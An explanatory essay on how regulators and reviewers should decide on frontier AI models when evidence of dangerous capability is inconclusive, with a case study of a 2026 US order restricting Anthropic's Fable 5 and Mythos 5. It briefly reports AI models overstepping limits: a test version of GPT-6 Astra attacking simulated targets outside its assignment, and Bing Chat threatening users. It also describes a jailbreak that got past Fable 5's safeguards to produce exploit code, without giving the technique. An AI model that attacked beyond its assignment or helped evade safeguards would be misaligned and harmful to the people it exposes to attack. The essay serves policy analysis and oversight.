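*Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that no country can prove absolutely that it has no classical scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, because the disease develops slowly and no test works on live animals. In 2013 the EU therefore replaced the status "free of classical scrapie" in its animal-health law with "negligible risk", an honest description of a danger that nobody has found. How confident the authorities can be depends on how many animals they test, how common they assume the disease would be if present, and how accurate the test is.

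The regulator wrote that Model M could not carry out a network attack. It could have written that the model failed 30 one-hour attempts on one undefended network without web access, that its success rate under those conditions is probably below 9.5%, and that nobody has tested whether longer attempts would succeed. It could then have given its estimates of *p* and *s*, its reasons for them, and the resulting probability.

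Because *p* and *s* are largely guesses, a single figure like 14.6% looks far more precise than it is. The regulator can avoid this by using ranges. If it believes that *p* is between 10% and 50% and *s* is between 0.6 and 0.9, the remaining probability is between 1% and 29%. This range is wide, but the regulator was just as uncertain when it wrote "could not", and the range lets readers see that uncertainty. The calculation also shows which further evidence would help most. If *s* were known to be 0.9, the top of the range would fall from 29% to 9%.

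As with the density of titanium dioxide, a procedural reviewer shouldn't replace the regulator's *s* with another value. But the reviewer could fault the regulator for never asking how likely the test was to find the capability, or for claiming an *s* of 0.9 based only on the developer's word.

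## Deciding, and reviewing the decision, when the evidence stays inconclusive

A regulator that can't tell whether Model M can attack a network still has to allow or block its use, even while it orders more tests. If neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on which side had to prove what, and on what happens when that side fails.

### Burden of proof and the default

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question, and the default is what then happens to the product. In Model M's country, a developer needs approval before release, so it must show that its model is safe enough, and inconclusive evidence keeps the model off the market. If the model were already on sale, a regulator that wanted to withdraw it would normally have to show a danger, and the same evidence would leave the model on sale.

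The regulator seems to have reversed the burden of proof when it approved Model M. The developer had to demonstrate safety, but the file showed only that one short test had not found a danger. A reviewer can identify this mistake without judging how dangerous the model is.

Lawmakers also have to choose a standard of proof, meaning how sure the decision-maker has to be. In ordinary civil cases, English and American courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. That standard works fairly well when a mistake would harm either side about equally, as in a dispute over an unpaid bill. But wrongly restricting a frontier model may do far more or far less harm than wrongly allowing it.

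### Weighing the two mistakes

A regulator can derive its standard of proof from the cost of each mistake. Suppose that keeping Model M off the market for a year would cost the public €10 million in lost benefits, and that releasing it would cause €200 million of damage in that year if it can attack networks. (Both figures are invented.) The regulator should restrict the model if

*q* × *L* > *C*

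where *q* is the probability, after testing, that the model has the capability, *L* is the loss from releasing a model that has it, and *C* is the cost of the restriction. Dividing both sides by *L* gives a threshold of *C*/*L*. Here the loss is 20 times the cost, so the regulator should restrict Model M if *q* is above 5%.

Whether the remaining chance that Model M can attack a network exceeds 5% depends on how good its test was. If the test catches 60% of capable models, the remaining chance is 14.6% and the expected damage is €29.2 million, so the regulator should restrict the model. If the test catches 90%, the chance is 4.1% and the expected damage is €8.2 million, so the regulator should allow its release. Two officials could agree on the damage, the benefits and the 30% starting probability, and still disagree about the release because one of them trusts the test more.

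With these numbers, the test has to catch about 88% of capable models to justify a release. It would have to catch 53% if the regulator had started from a probability of 10%, and 95% if the regulator had started from 50%.

The rule also helps a reviewer see whether a dispute about the test matters. If the probability of danger is 14.6%, the regulator should restrict the model when the loss is more than about 7 times the cost. If it is 4.1%, the loss must be more than about 24 times the cost. If everyone accepts that the loss is 50 times the cost, the regulator should restrict the model either way, and the dispute about elicitation doesn't affect the decision. A regulator that waits until danger is more likely than not is acting as if the loss were only twice the cost of a restriction.

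The loss should include only damage that the restriction would prevent. If criminals could do half the damage with a rival's model, restricting Model M would prevent only €100 million of it, and the threshold would rise to 10%. The cost should include lost benefits that are easy to overlook, such as the flaws security firms would have found in their clients' networks using the model.

The rule is much less useful when the possible loss is almost unlimited. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to mitigate the risk that AI causes human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability, but consider it generally agreed that the probability isn't zero. If the loss were 10,000 times the cost, the threshold would be 0.01%. For a negative result to bring a starting probability of 30% down to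 that level, the test would have to catch 99.98% of capable models. Nobody could show that a test was this good. Even a test that had found the capability in 100 out of 100 capable models might still miss it in 3% of capable models generally.

Someone who accepted those stakes would therefore restrict every frontier model with a similar starting probability, whatever the evaluations found. That doesn't refute Druzin and colleagues, since a state can regulate AI without banning it. But a regulator that reasons this way should admit that it based its decision on the size of the potential loss rather than on the test results.

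### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the usual legal basis for acting on an unproven danger. Ferri's *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies* traces the principle's formal recognition to the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the precautionary principle, and observed that interpretations differ mainly in how much uncertainty can prompt action. Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle* compared eight EU directives and regulations. Some required good evidence of potential harm and provided for soft measures such as codes of practice, while others allowed product bans on less evidence. A regulator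 that cites "precaution" therefore hasn't yet given a reason for its decision, and a reviewer has to look up what the particular law requires.

The EU's courts developed their version mostly in cases about food. In March 1996, British authorities reported a new human brain disease, probably caught by eating beef from cattle with mad cow disease. A week later the European Commission banned exports of British cattle and beef, although scientists weren't yet certain whether the cattle disease could pass to humans. As Ferri recounts, the Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998, ruling that the EU's institutions may protect health without waiting for the "reality and seriousness" of a risk to become fully apparent.

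Italy went further on much weaker evidence when it suspended trade in foods made from certain genetically modified maize in 2000. Dąbrowska reports in *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market* that an Italian scientific institute had found residues of modified protein in the foods but no apparent danger to health. An EU scientific committee then concluded that Italy's information gave no specific scientific grounds for thinking the foods dangerous. Monsanto and other companies sued in an Italian court, which asked the European Court of Justice how much evidence such a ban needs.

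In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003), the European Court of Justice held national governments to the same conditions as the EU's institutions in *Pfizer*. A government may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and its risk assessment must be as complete as the circumstances allow. If the data are too poor for a full assessment, the government may still act, provided that it has specific evidence from which it can reasonably conclude that the measure is necessary. That evidence must include the most reliable science and the latest international research.

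The Court accepted less than full proof partly because the measure was temporary and the foods had passed only a limited safety check before going on sale. In its press release, *The Mere Presence of Residues of Transgenic Protein in Novel Foods* (2003), the Court stressed that a government must give detailed rather than general grounds. The judges left the final decision to the Italian court, but Dąbrowska took the ruling to mean that Italy's ban had not been justified.

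*Monsanto* concerned inadequate data. Two weeks later, in *Commission v Denmark* (2003), the Court addressed inconclusive studies. It held that precaution can justify a restriction when studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, but real harm is still likely if the risk materialises. Denmark still lost, partly because, as Dąbrowska notes, its approach to risk was too hypothetical.

Under these rulings, a regulator would therefore need more than an inconclusive test to take a model like Model M off the market. Thirty failures in a weak test don't point to any specific risk. The regulator's case would be stronger if the logs showed that the model had taken over an administrator's account in three of the attempts, or if similar models had completed the attack when testers gave them more time.

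The judges would probably also ask where the 30% starting probability came from. If the regulator had derived it from the results of similar models, it would count as evidence. If the regulator had picked it to be on the safe side, the judges might call the risk hypothetical, even though the cost rule favours a restriction. A regulator has to satisfy the law of precaution even when the cost rule gives a different answer.

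Opponents of an approval can also invoke the precautionary principle. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* uses Joanne Scott and Ellen Vos's image of the principle as a shield for defending restrictions and a sword for attacking decisions that protect people too little. Sweden used the principle as a sword in 2007, when it challenged the Commission's approval of the weedkiller paraquat. Studies from Guatemala and France suggested that farm workers could absorb more paraquat than the legal limit. The Court of First Instance annulled the approval, holding that solid evidence which raises reasonable doubts about safety can justify a refusal even if it doesn't resolve the scientific uncertainty.

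In 2011, France lost a similar challenge to looser controls on brain diseases in sheep and goats because the judges accepted that the risk to people was very low. A campaign group challenging the approval of Model M, if a court would hear its case at all, would have a better chance by showing a large risk than by only listing unanswered questions.

### Provisional measures

A restriction is easier to defend if it is temporary and the authority uses the time to find out more. The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, makes this a legal condition. Article 5.7 exempts a government from the usual risk assessment where the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the government must then:

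1. rely on the pertinent information that is available
2. adopt the measure only provisionally
3. seek the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk
4. review the measure within a reasonable period

The agreement doesn't cover AI models, but a legislature could copy these conditions almost word for word.

A WTO member can lose a case on the last two alone, as Japan did in 1999. To keep out the codling moth, an orchard pest, Japan made exporters prove separately for each variety of apple or cherry that their treatment killed the insect. In *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products*, the Appellate Body ruled against Japan because Japan hadn't looked for evidence on whether the variety made any difference, and hadn't reviewed the requirement within a reasonable time. The agreement had been in force for only about four years, but that was long enough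 because the missing information would have been relatively easy to collect.

By that reasoning, a regulator that restricted Model M "until better tests are available" and then ordered no tests would struggle to defend the restriction within months, because testers can repeat a simulated attack much faster than researchers can study a pest.

New evidence can also reopen a question that scientists had considered settled. The European Community had described its ban on five of the six growth hormones in the beef dispute as provisional. The WTO panel required a "critical mass" of new evidence before it would treat the old evidence as insufficient. In 2008 the Appellate Body rejected this test as too inflexible. If a competent evaluator published results that cast serious doubt on the evaluations a model had passed, a regulator in a comparable position could restrict the model without first proving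 those evaluations wrong.

It is less clear how much evidence a provisional measure needs. *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient* finds no definite standard of proof for precautionary trade measures, because the science behind them is by nature incomplete or inconclusive. The European Commission's guidance of 2000, as Ferri summarises it, mostly sets requirements for the measure itself. The measure must be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with similar measures and based on an analysis of costs and benefits, and the authority must review it as new data arrive. The authority should also be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. For a frontier model, this responsibility would usually fall to the developer, who has the model and the logs.

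The cost rule explains why a temporary restriction can be better than a final decision. Suppose again that a 14.6% chance remains that Model M can attack networks. The regulator keeps it off the market for a month, which costs about €1 million, and orders a new test that catches 90% of the capable models that the first test missed. There is a 13% chance that the new test finds the capability, in which case the regulator extends the restriction at a cost of up to another €10 million. There is also a 1.5% chance that the capability exists and both tests have missed it, which would lead to €200 million of damage. Altogether the expected cost is

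€1m + 0.13 × €10m + 0.015 × €200m ≈ €5m

By comparison, a year-long ban costs €10 million and an immediate release has an expected cost of €29 million. The saving comes entirely from the new test. Without it, a month's restriction would cost €1 million and leave the regulator facing the same choice with the same evidence.

### Developers that "cannot rule out" a capability

Some developers have their own rules for acting on inconclusive evidence. Their safety policies describe thresholds of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Since 2025, companies have repeatedly applied these safeguards without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

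Anthropic took precautions without conclusive evidence in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls ASL-3. These are meant for models that could substantially help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. It added filters against weapons-related misuse and made the model's weights harder to steal. It also reserved the right to relax the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. This resembles a provisional measure, although Anthropic didn't set itself a deadline.

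OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability, though it acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it gave a model a precautionary "High" rating for cybersecurity for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

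The most serious case so far is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the level above "High" (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model, starting with a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

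Later that month, The Next Web reported on British government tests in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. With OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs by tampering with software those targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol had done the same in 6.3% of runs.

OpenAI replaced its precaution with a finding after 25 days. The finding affected what most customers could do with Astra but didn't keep it off the market. This pattern fits the cost rule, because a filter costs a developer much less than withholding the product. If a filter for Model M cost €1 million and prevented all the damage, the regulator should require it at any probability above 0.5%. "Cannot rule out" may therefore be a good enough reason for a filter but a poor one for a recall, and a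 regulator shouldn't cite the companies' filters as precedents for a ban.

No evaluation can establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so it is literally true of any frontier model that developers "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. The phrase is informative only if the developer explains what changed, as Anthropic did to some extent by comparing Opus 4 with its predecessors. A reviewer should also ask for a probability, even a rough range, because "cannot rule out" could mean 1% or 40%.

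Developers also write these rules for themselves and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A default set by law would have been harder to change.

### Should regulation wait for evidence?

Many politicians and researchers oppose regulating AI to address risks that nobody has demonstrated. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against this view but quotes its main statements. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties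 from advanced models. An article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others asks for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The online version of the *Pitfalls* paper also quotes the investor Martin Casado, who wants new rules only once regulators understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that from existing computer systems.

Casado's point about marginal risk is probably the best argument on this side. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine, restricting the model takes away its benefits without preventing any harm. A regulator needs evidence about what the model adds to know whether that is so. The cost rule also doesn't help a regulator that has to invent the numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, argue that there are no past data with which to calibrate estimates of the risk from human-level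 AI. If they are right, an official who wants a ban can enter a risk of 10%, one who wants a release can enter 0.1%, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Meanwhile, a ban does real harm to the people who would have benefited from the model.

Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence is biased, because the people best placed to produce it often have reasons not to. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and some have no precedent until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. (By the calculation used for Model M's 30 failures, nine clean flights alone exclude only failure rates above about 28%.)

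Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation, and quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real, so this history justifies some suspicion of such calls but doesn't show how often they are a delaying tactic. Finding that out would also require counting the cases in which a demand for more evidence prevented a pointless rule.

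Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that the less a government knows, the more it needs process rules that require developers to test, document and disclose.

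That concession brings the two sides quite close together. Bommasani and his co-authors ask for strong evidence only before highly committal policies, and a duty to report test results commits a government to very little. The two sides would still disagree about rules that fall in between. A duty to get approval before release, for example, seems procedural, but it is as substantive as a ban if the regulator refuses. Process rules also take staff time and create a risk that confidential material leaks, so the case for them is that what a regulator can learn from them outweighs these drawbacks.

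The evidence has changed more for some dangers than for others since 2024. Models have completed simulated attacks on company networks and broken into Hugging Face, so a regulator worried about hacking could now meet a fairly demanding standard of evidence. For biological weapons, the trial with 153 novices did not rule out even a doubling of their chances of success. Waiting for stronger evidence can also mean waiting until harm occurs, since some of the strongest evidence on hacking came from a real break-in.

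### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer of a precautionary decision can't say whether 5% was the right threshold, because that depends on how much risk a society accepts. But the file should contain six things, whether the decision is to release a model or to restrict it.

| What to look for | What Model M's file contains |
| --- | --- |
| A statement of how uncertain the evidence is | "Could not carry out a network attack" |
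| The default, and who had the burden of proof | Nothing |
| The costs of both mistakes | Nothing |
| The alternatives that the regulator considered | Nothing between approval and refusal |
| A date on which the decision expires | None: the approval is permanent |
| The test results that would change the decision | None |

The reviewer needs only rough figures for the harm a needless delay would cause and the harm from failing to prevent an attack. With these, the reviewer can check whether the regulator considered both mistakes and whether its decision would still be justified if its estimates were off by a plausible amount. An official whose career would suffer after an attack, but not after a needless delay, may well overlook the harm from delay, while one under pressure from industry may overlook the harm from an attack.

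The alternatives deserve more attention than they usually get, since a good one can make the original dispute irrelevant. Suppose the regulator could limit Model M to vetted security firms. That would cost €6 million a year in lost benefits and cut the possible damage from €200 million to €20 million. Adding the cost of each restriction to the expected damage gives:

| Option | If the chance is 14.6% | If the chance is 4.1% |
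| --- | --- | --- |
| Release to everyone | €29.2 million | €8.2 million |
| Release to vetted firms | €8.9 million | €6.8 million |
| No release | €10 million | €10 million |

The limited release has the lowest expected loss in both columns, and would for any probability between about 3% and 20%, so the two officials who disagreed about the quality of the test could both approve it. If the file shows that the regulator never considered this option, a reviewer can fault the decision for much the same reason that the US Supreme Court faulted an agency that failed to consider requiring airbags.

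The regulator has to plan ahead to set an expiry date and name the decisive tests. It could let the vetted firms use Model M for 90 days while testers repeat the attack with web access, a ten-hour limit and several different networks. If Model M succeeds, access stays limited to those firms. If it fails and the new test is good enough, the regulator releases it to everyone. Lowering the probability that Model M has the capability from 14.6% to below 5% would require the new test to catch about 70% of the capable models that the first one missed. The testers could estimate the share it catches beforehand by running both tests on models known to have the capability.

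The regulator also has to decide what happens if the 90 days pass and nobody has finished the test. If the restriction lapses automatically, the developer gains by being slow to provide access. If it continues, the regulator can leave it in place indefinitely without ordering the test. One solution is to continue the restriction if the developer withheld access or documents, and let it lapse if the regulator had everything it needed and didn't run the test. A reviewer could determine who caused the delay from the dates on the letters between them.

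## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two frontier models without publishing any of its evidence. The order included no reasons, expiry date or test for lifting it, and it lasted 18 days. Enough information has since become public to review the decision in outline, although much of it comes from Anthropic, the company subject to the order.

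### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

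Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon called administration officials about this on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

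On Friday evening Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries a report by Bloomberg journalists who saw a copy. Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence until further notice to give any foreign national access to either model, and it faced civil and criminal penalties for disobeying. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

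Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 remained restricted. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

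On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look proactively for security problems and address them, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW describes. Fable 5 was back online the next day.

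### What the public knows, and from whom

Lutnick's letters are the firmest evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the first letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The government's reasons are much less certain, because Lutnick didn't explain in that letter why the restrictions were necessary.

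In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The company also says it had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order and considered the vulnerabilities in it minor.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the opposing account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks says a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. He says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

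Unnamed sources gave different accounts of the hours before the order. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and didn't describe the threat. Both accounts could be true if the ultimatum followed the talks.

Press accounts also differ on what the government had agreed to before the release. One source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government knew the release date and did not object. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company says the government tested Fable 5 and approved it. Not objecting isn't necessarily approval, so a reviewer would need the correspondence to find out which account is right.

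Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. In July, he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the department.

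CAISI may therefore have produced an assessment that supported the order. But its only known conclusion is that Fable 5's old and new safeguards are both extraordinarily strong, and the only source for this is Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness apparently prompted the order. Anthropic doesn't say when they reached that view.

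### Why the government might act fast and in secret

The government had good reason to worry about the underlying model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using the same abilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which questions much of the legal theory behind the order, accepts that a finding of risk from foreign military intelligence "has a factual basis in public record".

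If officials believed on Thursday night that the safeguards had failed, they also had to consider that someone with worse intentions than Amazon might find the same technique. A shutdown can be reversed, unlike a theft of secrets. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 10% chance that the jailbreak unlocked the model's full hacking ability, which would cause $50 million of damage a day, and that each day offline cost the public $2 million. The expected damage would be $5 million a day, so switching the model off would be justified. If further tests had brought the chance below 4% by the eighteenth day, the expected damage would be less than $2 million a day, and the same calculation would no longer support the order.

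Officials could also have checked how urgent the problem was. The model had been public for only three days, and Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. Searching the logs might have shown whether anyone else had used the technique. A reviewer should look for a record that the government asked for such a search.

The government had a good reason to keep the technique from the public, because publishing it before Anthropic had blocked it would have helped attackers. The government may also have had intelligence about foreign hackers that it couldn't disclose. It is less clear why it left the details out of its letter to Anthropic, whose engineers had to fix the fault. The technique also became much less sensitive once the new classifier blocked it.

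### What should have been in the file

To support the order, the Commerce Department's file would need Amazon's report, CAISI's analysis of it, the results of the government's tests before release, and whatever Anthropic said in its defence on Friday. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter. CAISI might have completed its analysis in that time if it already knew the model, but an analysis written the following week could not have supported the decision. Under the principle the Supreme Court applied in *State Farm*, the government also couldn't fill a gap in the file with Sacks' later explanation or Kessler's testimony.

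Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for much of this material on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) lists their 12 questions. They asked which technical evaluations the department had relied on, who had taken part in them, whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. They requested answers by 26 June and offered to meet in private if the material was classified, so secrecy alone wouldn't have been a good reason to refuse.

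### The comparison with other models

The House members also asked whether other models had the same capability. Anthropic ran that comparison after the order and reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the one exploit could reproduce it, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An American licence requirement can't stop Chinese intelligence from using a Chinese model, so if Anthropic's results are right, the order did little to keep these particular abilities from China.

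Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

These tests are good evidence that what Amazon demonstrated was not new, but weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could do. A task that every model can complete can't show whether the jailbreak also unlocks abilities that only the strongest model has. Amazon's researchers may have found only simple flaws because the jailbreak couldn't help find harder ones, or because they didn't try anything harder.

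To settle this, testers could have collected tasks that Mythos 5 completes and Claude Opus 4.8 fails, then tried Amazon's technique on Fable 5 with each of them. If Fable 5 had failed all of, say, 20 tasks, its success rate on such tasks would probably have been below 14%. Several successes would have strongly supported Sacks. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but its public account doesn't describe a test like this. Anthropic does say that government, outside and internal testers had together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

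An administration official gave Axios another reason for treating Anthropic differently: other models don't surpass the bar set by Mythos. That may be true of the underlying models, but a spy who uses Fable 5 gets only what its safeguards let through. The relevant comparison is therefore between a jailbroken Fable 5 and the best alternative the spy already has.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to carry out, and how easily others could learn it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, and perhaps high on ease, since Anthropic officials called it relatively simple. The main unknown is how many kinds of attack it helps with. The companies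 have an interest in a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor, so a regulator would want to set its own thresholds. But if officials recorded their scores on any such scale, a reviewer could at least see which factor had worried them.

### Whether the order fitted the finding

Written out as premises, the case for the order is strong at the start and gets weaker:

| What the order assumed | Public evidence |
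| --- | --- |
| The underlying model could help a foreign military-intelligence service | Strong, and Anthropic agrees that the model is exceptionally good at hacking |
| Fable 5's safeguards no longer kept users from those abilities | One jailbreak, whose importance the two sides dispute |
| Foreign military intelligence could get access | Little; Anthropic already blocked foreign adversaries, though a spy might pose as someone else |
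| Only a ban on all foreign nationals would prevent this | None |

The finding about Amazon's technique also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic relied on choosing its users carefully. A way around Fable 5's safeguards isn't evidence of whether those users were trustworthy. Commerce may also have been worried about some of them, but it would have needed separate evidence for that.

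Nationality was also a poor proxy for danger. As written, the order let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but not a British hospital's security team. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The order also barred foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards.

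The government could have issued a narrower order, such as requiring Anthropic to block all cybersecurity requests on Fable 5 until a better classifier was ready, while leaving the rest of the model online. Fable 5 now passes requests its classifiers block to the weaker Opus 4.8, so users would still have had some help. If Sacks is right that Anthropic could have fixed the flaw instead of withdrawing the model, officials did consider one alternative. But the fix took up to two and a half weeks, so if Anthropic really had only 90 minutes, it had to withdraw the model.

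Without written reasons, a reviewer can't tell why Commerce lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. The new classifier explains the decision if Commerce was worried about Amazon's technique. But blocking one technique would have changed little if the worry was that foreign intelligence might obtain Mythos-level hacking skills in general. Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation may have persuaded Commerce instead.

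The public evidence makes a few days' suspension of Fable 5 defensible, but not an open-ended ban on both models for every foreign national. The unpublished file could change that judgement, particularly if CAISI found that the technique worked on harder tasks.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown describes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce imposes this requirement by sending the company an "is informed" letter, which is private and takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* says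 Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

No one had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. When a customer abroad uses Fable 5, the model stays on its servers and only its answer crosses the border. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law didn't cover it.

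Commerce's best reply may be that access can leak some of the technology through distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument because the export rules exempt compiled software from the same restriction, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein finds the government's legal position plausible but contested. The law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers could be such information. But the letter covered the models as a whole rather than dangerous answers.

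The House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the Act's process of consulting other agencies and notifying the public before treating something as an emerging technology. Kessler answered in July that no interagency review had taken place and that this kind of letter didn't require one.

### What a court could review

Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts therefore can't review an export order under the arbitrary-or-capricious test, which covers nearly everything discussed so far, including missing evidence and ignored alternatives.

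Courts can still review such orders in limited ways. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that such a company could win only if Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear command in the statute. Companies can generally also bring constitutional claims. So a court could have decided that using a model is clearly not an export, but it couldn't have reviewed whether Amazon's report justified the order.

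Legion LegalTech is an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from the president's emergency economic powers.

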